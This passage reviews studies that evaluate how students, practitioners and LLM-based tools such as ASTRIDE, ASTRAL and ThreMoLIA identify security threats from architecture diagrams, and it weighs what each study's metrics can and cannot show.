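Reviewers also have to decide which of the reported threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment on this with practitioners and first ran a pilot with 41 master's students. The students read about two routine tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a program on the cloud platform Kubernetes. They then judged 20 threats, half real and half invented by the researchers. Some students also got a data flow diagram, some could ask a version of GPT-3.5, and some had both.

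| Help | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the model hardly improved the students' judgement. It mainly made them accept more threats of both kinds. Students with both forms of help did little better than someone who tossed a coin for each threat.

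The groups had only about ten students each, so the poor results with a diagram may be due to chance, and Mbaka and Tuma concluded that the diagram made little difference. A diagram might matter more to someone searching for threats, since these students were given each threat with a written description and the affected component. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but every student who had it accepted its first answer, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that habit.

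### Programs that read architecture diagrams

Software might find some of the many threats that people miss. Bandara and colleagues evaluated their diagram-reading tool, ASTRIDE, mainly by examples and by its training loss, which measures how far a model's output is from the labelled answers. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found unsafe use of tools and a way to corrupt the agent's context.

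Bandara and colleagues don't report precision or recall. Even a perfect score would have been hard to interpret, because software generated both the training diagrams and their threats. A model could do well by learning which threats that software usually attaches to which boxes. They also saw signs that the models had fitted the training examples too closely.

ASTRAL instead addresses diagrams that are incomplete, as they often are. In *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026), a language model fills in the missing parts of an architecture and then looks for threats and attack paths. The researchers applied it to a heating network, a medical system and solar power equipment. They counted plausible trust boundaries and impossible attack paths, checked whether the parts were connected, and had another language model rate how coherent the description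 was.

None of these measures requires a list of the system's real threats. On the medical system, ASTRAL found an average of 4.8 valid trust boundaries with its standard settings and 7.9 when the model's output was more random. Either the standard settings miss real boundaries or the more random settings produce false ones that look valid, and these measures can't show which.

Huang and colleagues also asked 14 experienced practitioners from the first author's professional network to try the tool. The practitioners rated its usefulness 4.64 out of 5 and its trustworthiness 4.00. These ratings are good evidence that practitioners would like such a tool, but not that it finds the right threats. Filling gaps is also particularly risky in a design review, because a login missing from the plan may be the flaw, and a tool that adds one to the diagram could hide it.

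So neither evaluation shows that the tool finds flaws nobody had listed. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* comes closer to showing this. It tested three models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and the models suggested some plausible threats that weren't among the 745. Someone would have to check whether each of these could really happen before counting it as a discovery.

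### A test against known vulnerabilities

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) replaced the experts' list with vulnerabilities that definitely exist. The researchers used two applications that programmers had deliberately made insecure for people to practise attacking. One is a cloud service with seven known vulnerabilities, and the other is VulnBank, a banking application with 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE using fixed rules.

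At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The results for the bank show how much the input mattered:

| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA with only the data flow diagram | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA with some documentation | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA with more documentation | 52 |
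| The last two results combined | 58 |

ThreMoLIA's best versions covered all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support system, while Microsoft's tool covered none. This is the most relevant result for AI systems. Newer models may do better.

But the score doesn't count false positives. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That is reasonable for a design review, where nobody has written the code yet. Without a penalty for false positives, though, a tool could get a perfect score by listing every threat in every catalogue, leaving people to sort through thousands. A broad threat, such as "an attacker sends malicious input", could also cover several vulnerabilities. The 93% therefore can't be compared with the students' 36%.

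GPT-5's training data may also have included these public applications. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise their designs.

The combined result is a small test of whether the two versions' misses were independent. Of the 63 vulnerabilities, one version missed nine and the other missed 11. If the misses had been independent, both versions would have missed the same one or two (9 × 11 / 63 = 1.6), and together they would have found about 61. Both missed five, so together they found 58. Running the same model again helps, but, like asking another team from the same course, it can repeat some of the same misses.

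*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric identification systems. The tools did poorly, especially on the threats that experts had found. A language model matched the threats by comparing the meaning of their descriptions, so it may have failed to recognise some that were worded unusually.

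In another 2026 test, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy asked language models to sort threats against 5G networks into STRIDE's categories (*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*). Larger models usually did better, but not by enough to be reliable. Sorting threats is a narrower task than finding them, and a reviewer who puts a threat in the wrong category can still address the threat.

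### Experienced reviewers and AI systems

None of the experiments in which people searched for threats used an AI system. The students and professionals reviewed a publisher's software, a home monitor, a vehicle app, train doors, brakes and a collision warning system. Someone reviewing an AI agent has to consider more, such as what a manipulated model could do with its tools. Reviewers could therefore find a smaller share of the threats, or a larger share if they concentrate on a few well-known dangers like prompt injection.

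Most of the participants were also students with a few hours of training. The vehicle study suggests that experienced people may report fewer false threats, but it had two teams and no reference list, so it can't show whether they miss fewer real ones. The scores in the other studies count a trivial threat the same as one that could ruin the company, so a reviewer with 36% recall might have found all the serious threats or none of them.

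In a more useful experiment, experienced reviewers would rank the flaws they find in the plans for a real agent. A second team would then build the agent and try to exploit each reported flaw, including those missing from every catalogue. A third team would attack the agent without having seen the reports. The second team's results would measure the reviewers' precision without relying on a catalogue, and the third team's would reveal at least some of the flaws the reviewers had missed.
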